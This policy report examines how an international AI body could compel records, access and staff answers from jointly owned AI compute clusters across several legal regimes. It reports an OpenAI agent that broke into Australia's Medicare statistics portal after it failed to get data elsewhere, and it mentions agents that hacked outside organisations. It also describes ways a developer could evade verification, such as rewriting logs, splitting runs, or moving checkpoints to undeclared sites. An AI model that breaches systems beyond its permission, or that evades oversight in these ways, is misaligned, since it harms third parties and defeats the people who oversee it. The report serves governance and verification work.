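# How an international AI body could compel disclosure from pooled compute clusters

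## What a pooled cluster is and what can be demanded of one today

An AI cluster is a large set of specialised chips, usually in one building or on one campus, connected by links fast enough for them to work together on a single calculation. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use clusters to train AI models and then to run the finished models for customers. A pooled cluster is one that several developers or several states own, run or use jointly. Outsiders will find it hard to check what a pooled cluster is doing, because no one company or government directs all of it, and there may be no single party that holds all the evidence.

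Some governments now want an international institution that could help with such checks. If states set one up by treaty ("the body"), it would need a way to get records or answers from a pooled cluster, or to enter it, even when one of the parties is unwilling. As of December 2026, no international organisation has that power over AI computing. Inspectors and judges in nuclear, chemical and trade law have faced the same problem for decades, and much of what anyone can say about the AI case is based on their experience.

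### Training runs, FLOP and H100-equivalents

To train a model, developers pass text, images or other data through a program with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and software adjusts them until the output improves. A training run is this process from start to finish, and a large one can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. At intervals the software saves a copy of the parameters, called a checkpoint, so that a fault does not destroy the work. The same chips can later run the finished model for its users, and the two activities look much alike from outside the building because both use a great deal of electricity.

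The usual measure of a run's size is the number of arithmetic operations it took. One operation is a FLOP, and there are two ways to estimate the total. Someone who knows the hardware can multiply:

FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

An Nvidia H100, a chip that many developers have used for training, can do about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second on 16-bit numbers. If 100,000 of them ran for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 40% of peak speed, they would do about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of that total.

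Someone who knows the model instead of the hardware can use a rule of thumb:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Software cuts the training text into word fragments called tokens. The six stands for about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out the adjustment. A model with a trillion parameters and 50 trillion tokens again comes to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An investigator might get chip logs from one organisation and a description of the model from another, and can then compare the two totals. If they are far apart, something is missing or wrong. Developers also train models by having them practise tasks and learn from the results, and the formula leaves out the computing used for the practice.

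FLOP totals measure work done. Analysts measure a cluster's capacity in H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. Any treaty that uses this unit needs to specify the number format, because an H100 does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and newer chips have different ratios. Without a fixed format, the parties can disagree by a factor of two about the size of the same cluster.

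### Why anyone would share one

The most obvious reason to pool compute is money. A cluster of 100,000 H100s costs several billion dollars and draws about 150 megawatts, and few governments can find the chips, cash and grid connection on their own. Anna Sytnik, in *Интеллектуальное большинство* ("The intellectual majority"), writes that most states take part in discussing the rules of AI while a minority control the models, computing power and data. Pooling is one way for a state to join that minority. European states did it with LUMI, a supercomputer in northern Finland that a consortium of countries paid for together with the EU. Geography is another reason to pool, because some countries have cheap power and cold air while AI developers are mostly in others. Britain and Norway agreed in November 2026 to work more closely on AI, including on computing and defence, according to the Cabinet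 Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), though this falls short of sharing a cluster.

Politics limits who can pool compute with whom. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led technology alliance, in June 2026 and then co-founded a Chinese-led AI organisation. Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning that states that belong to both may lose their place in the American coalition.

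Any pooled cluster involves several parties. The host state is the state where the cluster is located. The operator runs the machines day to day. Partners are the states or companies that share in owning or directing the cluster, and tenants are the developers or government agencies that run their own work on part of it. A demand for evidence has to go to whichever party holds that evidence.

### Records, access and answers

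The body could ask for existing records, physical access, or answers from staff. It might want to establish how big a training run was, when it took place, whose it was and what it was for.

Cluster records are most useful for establishing a job's size and date. Every large cluster has a scheduler, a program that assigns jobs to chips, and its log normally lists which account ran a job, on how many chips, and when the job started and stopped. An analyst can use those figures to do the hardware calculation above. Billing files link the account to a customer, although the customer may be a front for somebody else. The job's purpose is harder to establish. A job that held 40,000 chips for 60 days might have been a language model or a climate simulation. To tell which, the body would need the training code, the list of data or a checkpoint, which the tenant is more likely to have than the operator.

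All of this depends on complete and accurate records. An engineer with the right permissions can delete or rewrite a log, and a developer can split one run into many jobs under different accounts so that none looks large. Outside records offer some protection. For example, the electricity supplier's meter readings would cast doubt on an operator's report of an idle month if they showed the building drawing 150 megawatts throughout.

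Physical access works better for finding undeclared hardware. Inspectors can count chips, read serial numbers, trace cables and look at the power supply. From the chip count, they can calculate the most computation the cluster could have done in a given period. At full speed on 16-bit numbers, 100,000 H100s could do at most about 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, whatever the logs contain. But an inspection reveals almost nothing about when the chips were used or for what, because each new job overwrites the previous job's data in memory. Fast links among all the chips suggest a machine for large training runs, though the same machine can also serve customers.

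Staff can explain things that inspectors can't find in the building or the files, such as what a job's code name stood for, who ordered the run, why it stopped on a particular day, and where a missing log went. They are often the best source on what a model is for, since the same general model can end up in a help desk or a military planning office, and the training code may be identical. They are a poor source on how large a run was, because few people remember chip-hours. They may also lie, or face prosecution at home if they talk. Their answers are most useful when inspectors can check them against the logs or a separate interview with a colleague.

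These three kinds of disclosure could not prove that a run did not continue somewhere else. The parameters of a trillion-parameter model take up about two terabytes at 16 bits each, which fits on a single drive. A tenant could train for two months on the pooled cluster, carry a checkpoint out and finish the job at a site the body doesn't know about.

### The Medicare breach

A recent case helps show why outsiders want such a power. Before dawn on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) was researching medical spending. It was an internal model without the safeguards of the public versions. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the timeline, based on emails and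 text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of evaluation and training runs. It wrote to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September.

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that 84 days passed between an OpenAI agent's first access to an Australian government health portal and the company's email to the agency. At least 29 of those days came after OpenAI had documented the breach. "It took until September 10 before there was any notification at all," the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters, as quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. Under OpenAI's own reporting framework, which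 the company can change, cases that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track", with a first notice as soon as possible.

OpenAI caused only part of the delay. Its email went to an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff found it about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office did not hear for nine days. The government's own systems had not detected the intrusion.

The case only partly supports a power to compel disclosure. It did not involve a pooled cluster, and OpenAI eventually wrote unprompted and offered supporting evidence. A more serious weakness is that a right to demand records would not have helped Australia in July, when nobody in Canberra knew there was anything to ask about. The government would have needed a standing duty on the company to report. A power to demand records becomes useful from the day of OpenAI's email, when the government has only the company's account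 of what happened and the logs behind that account are on the company's machines.

### Where matters stand in December 2026

No current agreement or proposal gives anyone the power to compel disclosure from an AI cluster. One is a treaty that does not provide for verification, and another is a non-binding request for it.

In Shanghai on 16 July, 29 states signed the treaty that set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through it article by article. Article 3 confines the organisation to civilian AI and lists its functions: matching supply with demand among members, building capacity, aligning strategies and technical standards, scientific cooperation, support for the United Nations process, and work with other organisations. The list does not include inspection or any right to demand information. Sytnik,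 who worked from the text published by Russia's foreign ministry, adds that members are to settle disputes by consultation, with no compulsory arbitration and no permanent independent body of technical experts. If a member refused to answer a question, therefore, no one would have the authority to rule on the refusal.

WAICO might one day gain such a power, but that seems a long way off. Its Council can create subsidiary bodies and can decide by a two-thirds vote when consensus fails, and Magliveras thinks it might one day issue legally binding principles. But a member can leave on a year's notice, and The Business Times, in *Waico*, notes that no G7 or EU state has joined, so even binding rules would not reach a cluster in the United States. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from the office that represents European standards bodies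 in China, describes WAICO's priorities as training, technology sharing and support for the UN. The organisation may not legally exist yet, because its agreement needs three ratifications and it is unclear whether a third state has followed China and Russia. China's foreign ministry said in November that China had been the first to ratify, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale*, and a Russian decree accepting the agreement took effect on 26 November, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*.

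On 21 September, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states" when models cross capability thresholds (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The Dutch government published the call the next day, by which time *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries. Stanciuc paraphrases the request as one for a body that would "verify compliance", which is stronger than the original. An institution could enable verification by publishing methods for states to use on one another, without inspectors or any right of entry. The call is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* points out.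 The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa have signed up to both the call and WAICO.

On 9 November, France's president and the leaders of five other states signed a declaration in Paris alongside Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies. The signatories promise common methods for evaluating models and publication of the "non-sensitive findings", according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Oversight stays with national authorities. This does not resolve the original difficulty with a pooled cluster, because several national authorities may each see only part of the machine.

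The UN General Assembly has created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. The panel's job is to assess existing research, and it has no right to demand unpublished data from a company or a state. Magliveras argues that neither forum can lead to binding law.

The United States and China, the two states with the most at stake, have been talking to each other instead, but their talks have produced nothing an inspector could use to demand disclosure. They announced an AI dialogue in September, and Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree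 on human control of military SI...* (2026), found no such agreement in the written statements from the talks.

Britain's plan is the least developed and perhaps the closest to this report's subject. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The G20 cannot make binding law, and its declarations are political promises. But its members include both the United States and China, while neither WAICO nor the September call includes both.

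## Who owns, runs and can open a pooled cluster

The operator of a pooled cluster usually has the job logs and the tenant has the training code, while somebody else may own the chips. The legal form the partners chose for the cluster largely determines whether any of these parties may release what they have, and whether a court can make them. States and companies have used four forms for shared computing or shared science: commercial contracts, EU joint undertakings, treaty organisations, and sites that one state hosts for another.

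Whatever the form, much of what an inspector can read depends on who has the encryption keys. A tenant can encrypt its files, including its code, so that only someone with the key, a long secret number, can read them. If only the tenant has the key, the operator can give an inspector every disk in the building and the inspector still won't be able to read the code. Job logs are easier to get, because the operator's software writes them.

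### Joint ventures and cloud tenancies

Most large clusters depend on commercial contracts. The best-known venture is Stargate, which OpenAI announced in January 2025 with the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX and Japan's SoftBank. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* describes it as a $500 billion private investment vehicle for AI infrastructure in the United States. Ownership can be even more distant. In September 2024, MGX, Microsoft, BlackRock and Global Infrastructure Partners launched a fund for data centres that could invest up to $100 billion. Such investors see accounts and board papers but may never see a log of the jobs a cluster runs.

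At Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe constructed the buildings, Oracle leases them and installs the chips, and OpenAI rents the computing power. Someone who wanted the history of one run there might have to ask Crusoe for the power readings, OpenAI for the code, and Oracle for the chip inventory, the logs and the records of traffic between the chips. A telecoms company would have some record of the data that left the site.

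Contracts determine who must agree to a release. Cloud contracts normally require the operator to keep a customer's data confidential unless the law requires disclosure, so a court order from a state with authority over the operator overrides that duty. A request from an international body would override it only if that state had given the body's requests legal force. Otherwise, the customer could sue an operator that complied voluntarily. Stargate's partners have not published their contracts, so outsiders don't know how long anyone must keep the logs or who manages the keys.

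Still, this is the easiest of the four forms for a host state to open. Nobody on the site has immunity, and police with a warrant can go in.

### EuroHPC and the AI gigafactories

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking is an EU body through which the Union and participating states jointly buy supercomputers, including LUMI in Finland. The Union can pay up to half the purchase and running costs of EuroHPC's AI supercomputers, according to EU Reporter, and ownership can pass to the hosting entity, the organisation that runs the machine, five years after the machine passes its acceptance test. The owner can therefore change without the logs being moved.

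The planned AI gigafactories are meant for the largest models, and the public share in them is much smaller. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the Union pays up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing equipment, and the participating states at least match it. A consortium, which will normally include private companies, pays the rest and all the running costs. If the Union pays the full 17% and the states only match it, the consortium pays 66% of the capital cost. The Joint Undertaking either owns the part its money bought, for at least five years, or spends the money on guaranteed computing time and owns none of the machine. A gigafactory can also be spread over several member states, with a hosting entity in each, so the logs of one run could fall under the laws of two or three countries.

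The hosting entity must send the Joint Undertaking's governing board an audit report by 31 January each year. The report covers only the Union's computing time, which is proportional to its share of the cost, so it would not include a private tenant's run on the rest of the machine.

The regulation also creates a public governance body for each gigafactory, made up of the Commission and the states that fund it. The consortium needs the body's approval before it gives access to non-EU entities that might raise security concerns, moves critical assets out of the EU, or changes who controls the site or what it is for. Otherwise the consortium manages the site itself. The contract between the two sides, the Hosting Agreement, must provide for EU scrutiny of the gigafactory to protect the EU's own assets and security. The Commission could use such a clause to refuse an outside inspector as easily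 as to admit one. Disputes under the agreement go to the EU's Court of Justice, and an international body that had not signed the agreement could not bring a claim under it.

Any right for outsiders would therefore need its own clause in the Hosting Agreement. In January 2026 member states had not yet seen a draft of the agreement, according to a Council of the European Union document (2026), although they had only weeks left to make binding commitments.

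### Treaty organisations

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has much stronger legal protection. Its site lies in both Switzerland and France, and its member states govern it through a Council. If either host could send in police or bring CERN before its courts, it would have more power over CERN than the other members have. CERN's *Protocol on the privileges and immunities* (2004) prevents this. Public authorities may not enter without the Director-General's consent, which they may presume only in a fire or similar disaster. No state may search or seize CERN's archives or any document it holds or owns, "wherever located and by whomsoever held". CERN also has immunity from legal process for its official activities, although the Council can waive it in a particular case.

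An AI cluster on these terms would be hard to open. A job log is a document held by the organisation, and a tenant's training code arguably becomes one too once it is on the organisation's disks. That would give a private company a protection it could not get at a commercial site. If the organisation kept a backup with a cloud provider in another country, the protection would cover the backup too.

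CERN's immunity has limits. CERN must cooperate with member states' authorities in the administration of justice and prevent abuse of its immunities. A member state can still take precautionary measures for its own security, though it should consult CERN first where it can. Member states can also take a dispute to a three-member tribunal, whose award is final. Staff immunity must be waived where it would obstruct justice and the waiver would do no harm, but the protocol does not require the Council to waive CERN's own immunity on the same grounds. All these routes belong to the member states, so an outside AI body would have to persuade one of them to act for it.

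A treaty organisation is easier to inspect in one respect, because its Director-General can grant access on their own authority, without asking a judge in Geneva or Paris. The founding states could go further and write a standing right of inspection into the treaty. This would be far easier before the cluster exists than after it has tenants with secrets to protect. Governments that shared uranium enrichment plants faced a similar choice.

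No treaty organisation yet runs a cluster for the largest AI models. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a similar body, a partnership of the United States, its allies and companies that would carry out the biggest training runs at heavily secured sites. A separate International AI Agency would monitor how states regulate AI, and would later add trial audits and inspections of data centres. If the partnership had immunities like CERN's, the agency's inspectors would need the partnership's consent to enter its sites.

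### Data embassies and campuses abroad

In June 2017 Estonia and Luxembourg signed an agreement that lets Estonia keep government data and systems in a data centre in Luxembourg. People call it a data embassy, but it is not legally an embassy, according to the explanatory notes to the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), the bill that put the agreement before Luxembourg's parliament. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations doesn't apply to it, so the two states copied much of the convention's protection into their agreement.

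Estonia owns the equipment and keeps it in space that Luxembourg provides. No Luxembourg official may enter without Estonia's approval, except in an emergency. The equipment is immune from every form of legal process, the stored data count as Estonia's archives, and Estonia may encrypt its communications however it likes. Either side can end the agreement with 24 months' notice, but Luxembourg must then return the data and equipment unopened, so it cannot gain access to the records by ending the agreement.

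The agreement's protections have two limits that an investigator might use. The agreement gives no immunity to individuals, so a Luxembourg court could summon a technician, though it probably could not make the technician reveal what is in the archives. The agreement also bars any use of the premises that breaks international law. If both states had joined an AI treaty and Estonia's use of its machines violated it, Luxembourg could take Estonia to binding arbitration. The international AI body could not, because only the two states can start a case.

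The American-backed campus in Abu Dhabi has a different legal basis. It is planned to have five gigawatts of computing, and G42, an Emirati technology company, is building the first part for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. Neither government has published an agreement that makes the site inviolable, so Emirati law applies there. Washington's influence comes mainly from export licences for the chips. The New Lines Institute (2026) recommends tiered security rules to prevent the chips from being diverted. Such rules would probably give American officials a good inventory of the chips but little information about the jobs run on them.

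Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that host governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate, and even close allies' laws don't always fit American interests. An attack on a foreign site might also destroy evidence, such as a job log with no copy elsewhere. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, and the fire suppression systems added water damage.

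Saudi Arabia has drafted a law that would offer foreign governments and companies a choice of arrangements. CST (2025), the Saudi communications regulator, put the Global AI Hub Law out for consultation in April and May 2025. The kingdom had not enacted it by the time of CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, an undated guide from a law firm. There would be three types of site, or "hub":

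- A private hub would serve one foreign government, which would run it under its own law with immunities like a diplomatic mission's. Saudi officials could enter only in emergencies.
- An extended hub would have an approved operator and would also follow the guest country's law. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) finds the draft unclear on whether it would get the same immunities.
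- A virtual hub would belong to a Saudi-registered provider, and each customer's content would come under the law of the customer's own country.

The virtual hub is the most interesting for disclosure because foreign courts could order the provider to preserve or hand over a customer's content, and Saudi authorities would help enforce a final order (O'Connell, 2025, *KSA*). The Saudi authorities could still step in if the kingdom's vital interests were at risk. Content means software, applications, data and other material that customers store, send or process (Pinsent Masons, *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*). Training code and checkpoints would fit that description. A log written by the provider's scheduler probably wouldn't, so it would stay under Saudi law. An investigator might therefore need an order from the customer's home court for the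 code and a Saudi order for the log of the same run.

The Saudi cabinet could end any of these arrangements on national security grounds. The law's protections would then last another 120 days so that customers could move out, compared with Estonia's 24 months. Bahrain has also used ordinary legislation, passing a law that allows foreign law to govern designated cloud sites. ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* (2026) dates that law to 2018.

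International advice on data embassies has so far focused mostly on preventing outside access. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) recommends that agreements permit end-to-end encryption with no keys held by intermediaries, and define and log every request for access or disclosure from the host state or anyone else. It also suggests independent oversight, for example by a joint commission that regularly reviews telemetry (automatic readings from the machines) and audit results. A body seeking evidence might start with such a commission, which would already have some of it.

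### Who holds what

The published legal texts cover ownership and entry but seldom mention job logs or keys. The table therefore lists the party most likely to hold the logs and keys, based on who runs the machines.

| | Commercial venture or tenancy | EU gigafactory | Treaty organisation on CERN's terms | Data embassy on Estonia's terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Operator, and the chips' owner | Hosting entity; Joint Undertaking for any part it owns | The organisation | Guest state |
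| Job logs | Operator | Hosting entity | The organisation | Guest state |
| Network records | Operator; telecoms company for outside traffic | Hosting entity; telecoms company | The organisation; telecoms company | Guest state; telecoms company |
| Training code | Tenant, with a working copy on the cluster | Tenant, with a working copy on the cluster | Tenant, with a working copy on the cluster | Guest state |
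| Encryption keys | Tenant, or operator if it manages them | Tenant or hosting entity | Tenant or the organisation | Guest state |
| Whose consent | Operator and tenant, under their contract | Hosting entity and tenant; possibly the Commission and funding states | Director-General for entry; Council to waive immunity | Guest state |
| Can the host state's courts override a refusal? | Yes | Probably, within EU law | No | No |

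### When one state orders disclosure and another forbids it

In 2013 an American judge issued a warrant for a customer's emails that Microsoft kept on a server in Dublin. Microsoft refused, and in 2016 an appeals court ruled in its favor. Congress settled the matter in 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, by passing the CLOUD Act. The act requires cloud and communications providers under American jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored.

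An American company that ran a cluster abroad would probably come under this law as a cloud provider. An American prosecutor could then use the law to get a tenant's files, but an international body could not. The act gives force to orders under American law and lets foreign governments that have an agreement with Washington, such as Britain and Australia, send orders directly to American providers. Those agreements cover serious crime and are open only to governments, not international organisations.

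By contrast, Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement agencies without the approval of the Chinese authorities. A company that breaks this rule can be fined up to five million yuan and lose its business licence. If an American court ordered an American provider to produce files from its servers in Shanghai, the provider could face contempt proceedings at home for refusing or a penalty in China for complying. American judges weigh the foreign law in such cases, but the Supreme Court held in 1987 that a foreign ban does not take away their power to order disclosure.

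It isn't clear that Article 36 would cover a treaty inspectorate, which is neither a court nor a police force. Beijing would decide, and it could block disclosure anyway under its laws on state secrets and data exports. But the article requires the authorities to handle foreign requests according to the treaties China has joined, so the answer would change if China joined a disclosure treaty.

Export controls can stop a disclosure that no privacy or secrecy law forbids. They cover technical information as well as goods, and under the American rules a company can "export" controlled technology without sending it abroad, by showing it to a foreign national or letting that person inspect equipment in a way that reveals it. An inspector could probably ask for a list of job times and chip counts without causing a problem, but a request for training code or the detailed design of the network might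 require a licence first. Work for a defence ministry comes under stricter rules. Governments can solve this problem by making exceptions. The American regulations already have them for the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear sites, and for inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but not for an AI body.

### A cluster with three owners

Suppose a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents stands in state H. States A, B and H own it together through a company under H's law, which is also the operator. The tenants are developer X, from A, developer Y, from B, and A's defence ministry, which has a tenth of the capacity. X trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip and 40% utilisation, the whole cluster would need about 29 days:

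100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 29 days

That assumes X has every chip. If the ministry keeps its tenth, which is 10,000 chips, X needs about 32 days. The ministry's chips could do 10²⁵ FLOP, the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, in 29 days.

The body now asks for the records of X's run. H controls access to the site, issues visas and commands the police, and its courts have authority over the operator. If H refuses, inspectors cannot enter, and H can forbid the operator's staff to talk. If H agrees, it can compel the operator to release the chip inventory and the logs.

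X has the training code and, if it was careful, the only keys. It can refuse to disclose them unless A makes it comply. A can also object on X's behalf, by declaring the code controlled technology and forbidding X to comply. A has its own reason to object to disclosure of the operator's logs, because the scheduler that assigned chips to X also assigned them to A's defence ministry.

B has no interest in X's run, but it may still obstruct disclosure. Y's jobs are in the same logs and on the same network, so Y could ask a court in H to stop the release. If the owners' agreement requires all three states to approve any disclosure, B also has a veto on the company's board. H's courts could probably override the veto, though B might then seek damages from its partners.

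The body can learn part of what happened without everyone's consent. With H's help but not A's, it could count the chips, read the electricity meter and take the entries for X's account from the log. It could then estimate the run's size and dates but not tell its purpose, because X's files would be unreadable. With A's help but not H's, the body could get the code, a checkpoint and whatever records X kept of its own work. It could estimate the run's size from the model's parameters and training data, but it could not check that estimate against the machines. B alone could provide little more than board papers and invoices.

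A different legal form would change who holds a veto. If the three states had built the cluster as a treaty organisation like CERN, H's courts would no longer have one, and the body would need the cooperation of the organisation's director, who answers to A, B and H together. If H had given A's ministry a data embassy covering a tenth of the cluster, neither H nor the operator could enter that part without A's consent. H could then open the other 90,000 chips to inspectors and still be unable to tell them whether X had finished its training run in the embassy.

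## How an international body could acquire binding powers

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, a rule set out in Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. In the example of the cluster with three owners, if A and H joined a disclosure treaty and B did not, B would have no duty under the treaty to disclose anything to the body, even though it owns part of the cluster.

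Companies do not sign treaties, and in many countries a company has no duty under one until the national parliament passes a law. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States must review the convictions of 51 Mexican prisoners, whom the authorities had not told of their right to contact their consulate. Texas refused to review one of the convictions. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held, in *Medellín v. Texas*, that Texas did not have to, because Congress had never given such rulings force in American law. The United States was in breach of its treaty duties even though Texas had broken no American law. Similarly, a treaty could require a state to give the AI body a job log while the operator that keeps the log has no legal duty to hand it over.

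The body might acquire binding powers in five ways. States could carry out a treaty through national laws, or give the body direct power over companies, as EU members have done with the European Commission. The UN Security Council could order disclosure. The partners could consent in advance in the contracts for the cluster. Other states could make disclosure a condition of trade.

### Treaty duties and national laws

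The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is probably the closest model, because it covers private industry. Member states must declare plants that make or use certain chemicals above set amounts, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely visit many of them. A member that suspects another of cheating can also request a challenge inspection of any site in that state. The inspectors have no police powers, so they depend on national law to enter a site that refuses them access.

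Australia passed its *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1994* three years before the convention took effect. Under the Act's original form, an OPCW inspector enters a site alongside an Australian inspector, with either the site operator's consent or a magistrate's warrant. The magistrate need only find, from sworn information, that the inspectors reasonably need their powers for the inspection, so nobody has to prove that the plant has broken the law. With a warrant, the team may use reasonable force. It can search the site, copy documents and operate electronic equipment, and in a challenge inspection it can question the staff.

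Under Australia's chemical weapons act, the director of the national chemical weapons office can demand documents by written notice, without a visit, and anyone who refuses without a reasonable excuse faces up to a year in prison. A false statement to an international inspector carries up to two years in prison. If a host state had similar offences for AI, its prosecutors could charge an operator's staff over a falsified job log.

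But when Australia learns of a challenge inspection, the minister "may", but need not, declare it to be one under the act, and the inspectors have no challenge powers until the minister does. If the minister did nothing, Australia might well be in breach of the convention, but the inspectors would still lack those powers. An AI law could avoid this by making the declaration automatic.

American law gives the owner more protection. Congress passed its act in 1998 (text in govinfo's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*). The government must first seek consent, which the owner can withhold "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses, the government can go to a judge, normally without the owner present. For a routine inspection, the judge must promptly issue an administrative warrant if the government swears that the plant is subject to inspection and that the visit meets the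 convention's rules. A challenge inspection needs a criminal search warrant, for which the government must show probable cause. Anyone who wilfully blocks an authorised inspection breaks the law.

The strictest test therefore applies to the most serious suspicions. Suppose a foreign state suspects a secret training run on an American cluster because it has an informer in the building. The state may not want to tell an American judge about the informer, and without that evidence the judge might not issue the warrant.

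The act also lets inspectors examine records, but not financial, personnel or research data unless the convention requires it. Under an AI law with the same wording, a court could treat billing files as financial data and training code as research data. The AI treaty itself would have to name those records for inspectors to see them.

National laws also take time. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration did not propose its main rules for industry until July 1999 (*Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations*, 1999). The rules did not cover Defense and Energy department sites, and they counted sites the government only leased as government sites. On a pooled cluster, country A's defence ministry might claim a similar exclusion for its tenth of the chips.

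A pooled cluster poses a larger difficulty because a warrant works in only one country. A warrant from H's courts would not obtain X's keys if they were in an office in A. The body would need working laws in A, B and H, and a developer that wanted to avoid disclosure could keep its keys in whichever state had not yet passed such a law.

### Direct power over companies

The members of the European Union have given the Commission power to deal with companies directly, without a new national law each time. Its nuclear inspectors have had such powers for decades under the Euratom treaty. The AI Act gives the Commission such powers over "providers", which here means developers that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market.

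The European Commission says it prefers to start with technical talks with the provider. If they are not enough, Article 91 of the act lets it require documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. The documents include a record of the computing power and time used for training, so the Commission could get two of the figures the body would want from X. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. Article 93 lets it require safety measures or have a model taken off the market.

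*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* of July 2026 sets out what access means. Access can include source code, the model's parameters, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and everything the provider's employees can reach. The European Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

A provider that withholds information or access risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the ceiling is €1.2 billion. Unless the Commission could count the turnover of its parent companies, a new joint venture with no turnover would risk only €15 million, a small sum compared with the billions that a large cluster costs.

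The European Commission's enforcement powers under the EU AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The Arabic news site Arab48 reports that the recipients included Chinese companies.

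By mid-October the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that hacked outside organisations during the summer, according to Euronews's *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), says the Commission had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient. In December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that it planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January.

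The act would reach only part of a pooled cluster. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the act covers any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Commission could therefore question X about a model on sale in Europe even if A, B and H were all outside the EU. It could not send the same request to an operator that provides no model of its own. The Commission's right of access to hosting infrastructure may not help either, because the machines that serve a finished model are often not the ones that trained it.

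These articles also do not let officials enter a building. In competition cases, the Commission's inspectors can enter a company's offices and seal rooms, but they need help from the national police if the company resists. An AI body with direct powers would probably depend on H's police in the same way.

It is also unclear when the act starts to apply to a model. Lawyers dispute whether it covers the summer's incidents at all (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). A Commission official said the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model got out and affected the EU market (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). On that view, the Commission could do nothing about a training run that stayed inside the cluster, for a model not yet sold in Europe, and a secret run would look much like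 that.

A worldwide body could have powers like the Commission's only if states transferred them by treaty. EU members did so within a union that has its own court and decades of shared legislation. The United States and China seem very unlikely to grant similar powers to a new organisation.

### A Security Council order

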